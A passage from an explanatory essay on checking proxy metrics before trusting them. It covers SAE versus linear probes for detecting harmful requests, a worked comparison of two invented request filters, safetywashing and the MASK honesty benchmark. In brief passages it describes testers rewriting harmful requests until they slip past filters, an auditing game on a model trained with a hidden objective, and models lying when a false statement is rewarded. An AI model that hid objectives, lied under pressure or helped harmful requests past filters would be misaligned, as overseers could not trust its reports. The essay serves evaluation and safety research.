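Smith and colleagues added a penalty on the square of each latent's firing rate. The penalty removed most of the latents that fired very often. At a given L0, the new SAEs reconstructed activations slightly less well than standard JumpReLU SAEs, so their curve is slightly worse on a plot of reconstruction against sparsity.

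Whether the new SAEs were more interpretable than the standard ones depended on how the team averaged the scores. There was no clear pattern when every latent counted equally, but the new SAEs tended to score higher when latents that fire more often were given more weight. The weighted average is closer to what someone sees when inspecting the latents active on a typical sentence. Smith and colleagues use a hypothetical SAE to show how the unweighted average can mislead. Most of its latents each detect one particular pair of words, so its average interpretability would be excellent, even though a small group of uninterpretable latents does all the reconstruction.

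They didn't test the new SAEs on steering or probing. They also warn that the penalty may just split a meaningless latent into several rarer, equally meaningless ones.

### Would a perfect SAE have won?

Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, argued in reply to the DeepMind post that these probing experiments are a poor test of SAEs. Even if an SAE split activations perfectly into concepts people understand, he wrote, a probe using a few of its latents might not generalise much better than an ordinary probe. In his view, the experiments test whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few concepts.

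A comment on Subhash and Josh's post gives reasons why even a perfect SAE could lose. The model may not represent the relevant concept as a direction at the layer the experimenters chose. Or the concept may combine many simpler ones, so that 16 latents can't capture it, while an ordinary probe can add up hundreds of weak clues. Smith and colleagues accept part of this. They say harmful intent may not be a simple function of a few concepts, and they became less sure that an ideal SAE should win.

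Neel Nanda, a senior author of both studies, replied that people need to detect harmful intent, so if linear probes can do it and SAEs can't, that counts against SAEs whatever the reason. He would have accepted a slightly worse result, but the size of the gap suggested to him that the SAEs had failed to find the right concepts.

Nanda's argument is strong for someone choosing a detector, but Marks's matters more for judging the curve. Finding no link between fidelity and probing performance shows that fidelity is a poor guide to probing. But if even a perfect dictionary could be outperformed at probing, the finding doesn't show that fidelity is unrelated to the dictionary's quality.

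Marks suggests a fairer test, in which people read the latents and decide which a classifier may use. Kantamneni and colleagues ran a similar test in which a language model ranked eight latents by relevance. On two datasets, keeping only the most relevant latent raised the out-of-distribution AUC by 0.02 and 0.05, far less than the AUC the probes had lost when the data changed.

*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) defends sparse dictionaries by arguing that linear probes also fail on new data when a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions. It recommends replacing the SAE's one-step encoder with a more careful search for the active concepts. On artificial data, this search recovered concepts that SAEs missed.

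### Personal data in customer messages

*Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025), by the interpretability company Goodfire, reports a case in which SAE probes did generalise better. The task was to detect names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses in messages to the AI agents of Rakuten, a Japanese technology company. For privacy reasons, the developers could train only on artificial messages, but the detector had to work on real ones.

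SAE probes found more of the personal data in real messages than any other probes, including attention probes, and Rakuten deployed them. But a small language model fine-tuned for the task did equally well when a detection had to match the exact words, and better when a partial match counted. Goodfire prefers probes partly because adding another one adds little overhead and leaves the existing ones unchanged.

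Goodfire gives several possible reasons for the difference from earlier results. The change from artificial to real messages may have been larger than in earlier work, many messages were in Japanese, and the probes classified individual tokens instead of whole prompts. Goodfire also used a smaller dictionary, with 8 latents per activation dimension, where most earlier work used 32. It expects larger dictionaries to split concepts more finely and generalise worse from small training sets. If so, enlarging the dictionary would hurt performance on this task even though it usually improves the curve, but Goodfire didn't test dictionary size separately.

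*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, points out that positive and negative results on classification need not conflict, because the studies use different latents, classifiers and baselines. It calls for comparisons that keep the model, layer, data and tuning effort fixed.

### Debugging datasets and auditing models

People can only train a linear probe to detect something they have already thought of and labelled. SAEs need no labels, so they may be more useful for finding problems that nobody expected. Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the best latents for separating their harmful and harmless examples seemed to detect question marks. Only the harmless set contained questions. They cleaned up this and other formatting differences before their main comparison, and the cleanup probably helped the linear probes too.

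Kantamneni and colleagues found that a latent for ungrammatical text often did not match the labels in CoLA, a standard dataset of sentences marked as grammatical or not. Many of the sentences where the two differed were in fact ungrammatical. When three language models voted on 1,000 of the sentences, the results differed from 25% of the labels. Another latent led the researchers to a flaw in a dataset for telling AI-written text from human text, where the AI texts more often ended with a full stop and the human texts with a space.

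The researchers could find both problems with ordinary logistic regression by looking at the examples it scored highest. Subhash and Josh still found SAEs considerably easier to use for this, because published SAEs come with descriptions of their latents. They also think their baseline would miss a misleading feature that was only the second or third most important in a dataset.

The evidence on auditing is similar. Marks and other researchers ran an "auditing game" in which teams investigated a model trained to have a hidden objective. SAEs at first looked like the best tool for part of this work, but searching the training data by meaning turned out to be a good alternative for auditors who have access to that data. Marks mainly concluded that training data is easier to understand without interpretability tools than he had thought.

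## How can a proxy frontier be tested before it is trusted?

Developers can check a tradeoff plot before they rely on it, and most of the checks take far less effort than a full trial on the downstream task. It makes sense to run the easier ones first, because they may show that the proxy needs fixing.

Suppose a company is choosing between two invented filters, Alder and Birch, to block harmful requests before they reach its chatbot. Each filter scores every request and blocks those above a threshold. Lowering the threshold blocks more harmful requests but also more harmless ones, so each filter has a tradeoff curve. The company is willing to block 1% of harmless requests. The table gives the share of harmful requests each filter blocks at successive checks.

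| Check | Alder | Birch | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' own figures | 92% | 86% | Alder, 6 points |
| Same prompts and operating point | 85% | 82% | Alder, 3 points |
| Prompts matched for length | 81% | 80% | Alder, 1 point |
| Attacks tailored to each filter | 46% | 58% | Birch, 12 points |
| Same attacks, average of five training runs | 48% | 57% | Birch, 9 points |
| Real harmful requests | 62% | 70% | Birch, 8 points |

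### Same axes, same operating point

Alder blocked 4% of harmless requests and Birch 2% at the settings their developers chose. When the company reruns both on the same prompts, with thresholds set so that each blocks 1% of harmless requests, Alder's lead falls from six points to three.

This check would have caught the RLHF plot that used a different reference model for KL than rival work did. It would also have caught the early comparison between a well-timed TRADES checkpoint and an overtrained PGD network.

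### A correct solution and a broken one

The company next asks three experts to label every test prompt, and scores their majority verdict as if it were a third filter. It blocks 96% of the prompts that the test labels harmful and 0.5% of those it labels harmless, which beats both products, as a correct solution should. The experts dispute the test's labels on the other 4% of the "harmful" prompts, so a future filter that blocked 98% of the prompts labeled harmful would probably be matching some of the test's mistakes.

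The sparsity-versus-fidelity curve fails this check at low L0, where an SAE built from the true features scored worse than one whose latents were all mixtures of features. When a real task has no known solution, developers can sometimes build an artificial version that has one.

One way to test a proxy frontier is to check that a deliberately broken method scores badly on it. The company tries a rule that blocks any request above a certain length, whatever its content. When the rule is set to block 1% of harmless prompts, it should block about 1% of harmful ones, but it blocks 34%, because the people who wrote the harmful prompts made them longer. After the company matches the two sets for length, Alder's lead over Birch shrinks to one point, because Alder had been relying on length more than Birch had.

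Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, found a published benchmark that fails this check. R-Judge asks a model whether records of AI agents' actions are safe or unsafe. Its headline score is F1, here the harmonic mean of precision and recall for "unsafe" verdicts. If a share π of the records is unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" has a precision of π and a recall of 1, so

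F1 = 2π / (1 + π).

In R-Judge, π is 0.527, which gives the program a score of 0.690. Five of the 21 real models scored lower, though all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. OpenAI's o3-mini recognised 97% of the safe records but scored only 0.702. Balanced accuracy, which averages a model's accuracy on safe and unsafe records, gives the program's constant answer 0.5, the same as guessing.

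Broken solutions can also be partly random, like the SAEs with frozen directions. These SAEs scored close to fully trained ones on some interpretability benchmarks, so a small lead on those benchmarks is weak evidence that a method is better.

### Attacks that adapt to each method

The company previously used a fixed set of prompts. It now lets a tester rewrite each harmful request up to 20 times per filter and see which versions get through. A request counts as blocked only if the filter stops every version that still asks for the same harmful thing. The thresholds stay the same.

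Alder now blocks 46% of the requests and Birch 58%, so the verdict changes. Alder had learned phrases common in published collections of harmful prompts, and the tester's rewrites removed them.

The tester has to study each filter separately, because a standard attack can miss a weakness in a particular design, as AutoAttack did with the dummy-class defence. Both new figures are still upper limits.

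### Several training runs

Birch's 12-point lead comes from one training run of each filter. The company trains both filters from five random seeds and repeats the attacks. Alder blocks 46%, 51%, 44%, 50% and 49% of the requests, for an average of 48%. Birch blocks 58%, 53%, 60%, 57% and 57%, for an average of 57%. The pooled standard deviation s, which measures how much runs of the same filter differ, is 2.7 points. For two averages of five runs each,

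smallest reliable difference = 2.306 × √(2/5) × s ≈ 1.46 × s,

where 2.306 is the usual multiplier for 95% confidence with two groups of five. This gives 4.0 points, so Birch's nine-point lead is reliable. With a single run each, the company would have needed a gap of about 8.9 points. The same calculation also disposes of Alder's earlier lead. If s is 1.5 points on the length-matched prompts, the smallest reliable difference there is 2.2 points, and Alder led by one.

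Many real differences are too small to detect with the number of runs used. *The Little Scientist* (Smith, 2026) compared ten ways of instructing an AI agent to write programs, with ten runs of each. Ten runs could detect gaps of 0.063 or more with reasonable confidence, but removing single parts of the instructions typically changed the score by 0.01 to 0.04. Detecting the larger of these gaps would have taken 27 to 45 runs per version.

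When retraining is too expensive, score fluctuations within a single training run give a rough idea of the noise. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) trained 20 one-billion-parameter language models, varying the random starting weights in ten and the order of the training data in the other ten. Benchmarks whose scores varied more between these models also tended to vary more between the last few checkpoints of one model (R² of 0.82 for starting weights and 0.86 for data order). Checkpoint fluctuations can therefore help identify noisy benchmarks, but they don't replace retraining when two methods score close together.

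### The real task and the strongest simple baseline

The company has 400 confirmed harmful requests from its own logs, which neither developer has seen. Alder blocks 248 of them and Birch blocks 280. As a simple baseline, the company trains a linear probe on the chatbot's activations, and the probe blocks 272.

All three filters are tested on the same requests, so comparing two of them depends only on the requests where they disagree. Birch blocks 58 requests that Alder misses, and Alder blocks 26 that Birch misses. If the two were equally good, the difference between those counts would have a standard error of √(58 + 26), or about 9.2. The actual difference is 32, or 3.5 standard errors. Birch and the probe disagree on 52 requests, which split 30 to 22. That difference of 8 has a standard error of 7.2, so it could easily be due to chance.

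Birch is therefore better than Alder, but the company has no good evidence that Birch is better than the probe. The company should run the tailored attacks on the probe too. If the probe withstands them, the company can save money by using it, since a linear probe costs almost nothing to run. In DeepMind's experiments on harmful requests, a similar baseline beat the SAEs, which a comparison among SAE designs alone would not have shown.

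### Rank agreement, with an interval

The company needs to compare more than two filters to learn whether the original test can help choose the next one. It scores ten filters on that test and on the real requests. The test orders 31 of the 45 pairs correctly, for a Kendall's tau of 0.38 with an approximate 95% interval of −0.13 to 0.73. The test therefore picks the better of two filters 69% of the time in this set, but the true figure for filters like these could be anywhere from 43% to 86%.

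The length-matched test with tailored attacks orders 40 of the 45 pairs correctly. Its tau is 0.78, with an interval of 0.47 to 0.92, so the company can reasonably use it to screen similar filters.

A correlation across a few methods, reported without an uncertainty interval, can suggest a strong relationship that isn't there. Wang and colleagues compared how well models recognised safe records in R-Judge with their safety scores on AgentHarm, which tests whether an agent carries out harmful tasks. The rank correlation was −0.64 across seven models, which looked like a tradeoff, but +0.02 across 18. When they drew seven of the 18 models at random, the correlation was 0.5 or stronger, positive or negative, a quarter of the time.

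Models from the same developer also tend to resemble one another, so 18 models carry less information than 18 unrelated ones would. Leaving out one developer at a time gave correlations from −0.22 to +0.39. The confidence interval should therefore come from resampling whole developers or model families instead of individual models.

### A proxy that chose training data well

Before spending millions of dollars to train a language model, developers often choose its training text by training small models on each candidate collection and seeing which does best. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, looked for a better way to score the small models. They used 25 text collections on which other researchers had already trained both small and billion-parameter models, so they could check every prediction against the larger models'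 average accuracy on ten multiple-choice benchmarks.

For each benchmark question, a 70-billion-parameter model wrote out a solution. Patel and colleagues then ran the small models over these solutions and recorded how often the next token was among a small model's five most likely guesses, giving common tokens more weight. This proxy put more than 85% of the pairs of collections in the right order, which corresponds to a tau above 0.70. The small models needed only about one hundred-thousandth of the computing power used to train a billion-parameter model. Ranking the collections by the small models' own benchmark accuracy took roughly 10,000 times as much computing to do equally well. (These figures leave out the cost of writing the solutions.)

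The method's main advantage is that it gets much more information from each question. A tiny model usually can't answer the question, so its accuracy stays close to chance whatever it was trained on. But it may still assign a high probability to the next word of a good solution, and each solution has many words to test. The solutions also answer the same questions the researchers used to judge the larger models. In a separate experiment ranking 18 reasoning models, the usual measure of how well a model predicts general web text had an average rank correlation of only 0.36 with their performance.

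It probably also helped that nobody had assembled the 25 collections to score well on this proxy. If developers added text in the style of the model that wrote the solutions, small models might predict the solutions better without the larger models becoming more capable.

Patel and colleagues reported the best of 80 candidate metrics, so its accuracy may be lower on new collections. No single metric was best everywhere. For the 18 reasoning models, even the best metric chosen with hindsight had an average correlation of 0.62. A weighted combination of metrics reached 0.81 on benchmarks that the researchers had not used to choose the weights. They have tested the method for choosing training data only on multiple-choice questions.

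### A proxy that failed near its ceiling

Smith's agents wrote programs to find motifs, short DNA patterns that proteins bind to. To save time, the agents worked with a 15-item benchmark, and Smith later tested their programs on a fuller 53-item one.

Among 114 programs that the model wrote in single, independent attempts, scores on the two benchmarks rose together only until the short benchmark reached about 0.87. The program with the highest score on the short benchmark did badly on the full one, so generating more programs and keeping the top scorer made the expected result worse. No agent had refined its work in response to scores, so selection alone was enough to cause the failure. The failure did not occur in a second batch, written with a different prompt, because the top scorer was sound.

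Repeated refinement could do even more damage. In the worst run, the score on the full benchmark rose from 0.816 to 0.844 and then fell to 0.699, while the agent kept improving its score on the short benchmark.

The ceiling also affected the comparison between methods. Of the ten sets of instructions, the shortest had the highest average on the short benchmark (0.891) and the most elaborate had the lowest (0.803). This large gap disappeared on the full benchmark, where the best program from the shortest instructions scored 0.874 and the best from the most elaborate scored 0.877.

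This evidence comes from one project with one language model, but benchmarks near their ceilings are common. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a study of 60 widely used benchmarks in which 29 had high or very high saturation, meaning the best models' scores were bunched together. A developer can look for the proxy score above which the relationship with task scores stops by plotting the two against each other for methods already tested on both. If it stops at 0.87, a proxy score of 0.95 is no better evidence of task performance than a score of 0.87.

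### Safety scores that follow general capability

A filter or training method can also score well on a safety benchmark because its developers applied it to a stronger model. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured how closely safety benchmarks follow general capability. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. After putting the benchmarks on a common scale, they computed each model's capability score as the weighted combination of its scores that varied most across models (the first principal component). This captured about 71% of the variation. They then calculated the Spearman correlation between the capability score and each safety benchmark, orienting the safety benchmarks so that higher scores meant safer models.

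| Benchmark | What a high score is meant to show | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating demographic groups alike | 0.33 |
| GCG | Resisting computer-generated jailbreaks | −0.28 |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 |
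| WMDP biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for bioweapons | −0.88 |

For comparison, the average correlation between two capability benchmarks was 0.68. About half of the safety benchmarks were closely correlated with capability, so a company could train a larger model and present its higher scores on them as progress in safety. Ren and colleagues call this safetywashing.

A benchmark with a high correlation isn't necessarily wrong, since a more knowledgeable model may really repeat fewer misconceptions. But when the correlation is high, a higher TruthfulQA score is poor evidence that a particular safety method works. Random scores would have a low correlation, so a low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark is good.

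The simplest control is to apply both methods to the same starting model. Ren and colleagues doubt that such rules last once a benchmark becomes popular. Early work on image classifiers' resistance to blur and noise used measures that corrected for overall accuracy, but later papers drifted away from them. They would rather build the control into the metric, and they give an example from calibration, which concerns whether a model is right as often as its stated confidence implies. A common measure, the Brier score, can be split into two parts:

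Brier score = calibration error + average of p(1 − p),

where p is the share of correct answers at a given level of confidence. A model that is 90% confident and right 90% of the time has no calibration error and a Brier score of 0.09. One that is 60% confident and right 60% of the time is equally well calibrated, but its Brier score is 0.24, which is worse. Across chat models, the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy. The square root of the calibration error alone had one of 0.20.

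In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to honesty. They put a model in a situation that rewards a false statement, then ask it neutral questions to find out what it believes. A false answer counts as a lie only if it contradicts the model's belief. Across 27 models, training compute had a rank correlation of 0.87 with the accuracy of their beliefs and −0.60 with their honesty. The benchmark would still need a check with a broken solution, because evasive answers don't count as lies and a model that dodged every question would get a perfect honesty score.

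Wang and colleagues controlled for capability statistically. They ranked models on AgentHarm, resistance to jailbreaks and general knowledge, removed the part of each safety ranking that knowledge could predict, and correlated what was left. The two safety rankings still had a correlation of 0.72 across 19 models, with an interval of 0.17 to 0.97. Both tests measure willingness to help with harmful requests, so the result supports a claim about that willingness, not about safety in general. AgentHarm also counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, which favours incompetent agents, and controlling for general knowledge may not fully remove that advantage.

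In the largest follow-up, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Safety benchmarks that claimed to measure the same thing often ranked the models differently. Accuracy on BBQ, which many companies report as their only measure of social bias, agreed more closely with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. Whether two benchmarks both used a language model as the judge was a better predictor of their agreement than whether they claimed to measure the same thing. Two tests of a proxy that use the same kind of judge are therefore weaker confirmation than two tests scored in different ways.

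### Is the proxy a better guide to small changes?

Downstream tests can be expensive, cover only a few situations and give noisy results. A developer adjusting one detail of a method might therefore learn more from a precise proxy than from the task itself.

For small changes, a proxy can be a better guide than a test of the task itself. Suppose a change improves performance on the task by one point, and the measured difference between the old and new versions has a standard error of three points. The task test will favour the better version only about 63% of the time. A proxy with almost no noise that favours the better version for 75% of such changes is a better guide. With nine times as many test cases, the standard error falls to one point, and the task test is right 84% of the time.

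Heineman and colleagues provide some support for the objection. They measured each benchmark's signal, the gap between the best and worst models' scores, and its noise, the fluctuation in a model's score across its last checkpoints. The ratio of signal to noise predicted how well small models' rankings on a benchmark matched those of larger models (a correlation of 0.79), but neither measure did so alone. Replacing accuracy with a smoother measure, such as the probability that a model assigns to the correct answer, often improved the ratio.

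However, these experiments compared small and large models on the same benchmark, so they don't show that the benchmark measures the right thing. Reconstruction error had the best ratio in the audit of SAE metrics, but it could still favour the wrong design.

The developer also needs downstream tests to establish that the proxy is right 75% of the time. With a limited budget, the developer could reasonably test perhaps 20 past changes of the same kind on the task, using enough cases to get clear answers, and count how often the proxy matched the results. If it matched on 15, the 95% interval for its accuracy is still wide, roughly 53% to 89%. That may be good enough for routine adjustments, where a wrong choice does little harm and the developer can reverse it at the next downstream test. It is too weak a basis for choosing a new design, because the proxy's accuracy on past changes may not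 carry over to it.

Developers can also make the downstream test less noisy. Heineman and colleagues got more reliable comparisons by averaging scores over several checkpoints and leaving out the noisiest parts of a benchmark. Running both versions on the same cases also reduces noise, as it did with the company's 400 requests. To broaden the test, the company could add long conversations and requests in other languages, even if it can collect only a few hundred of each.
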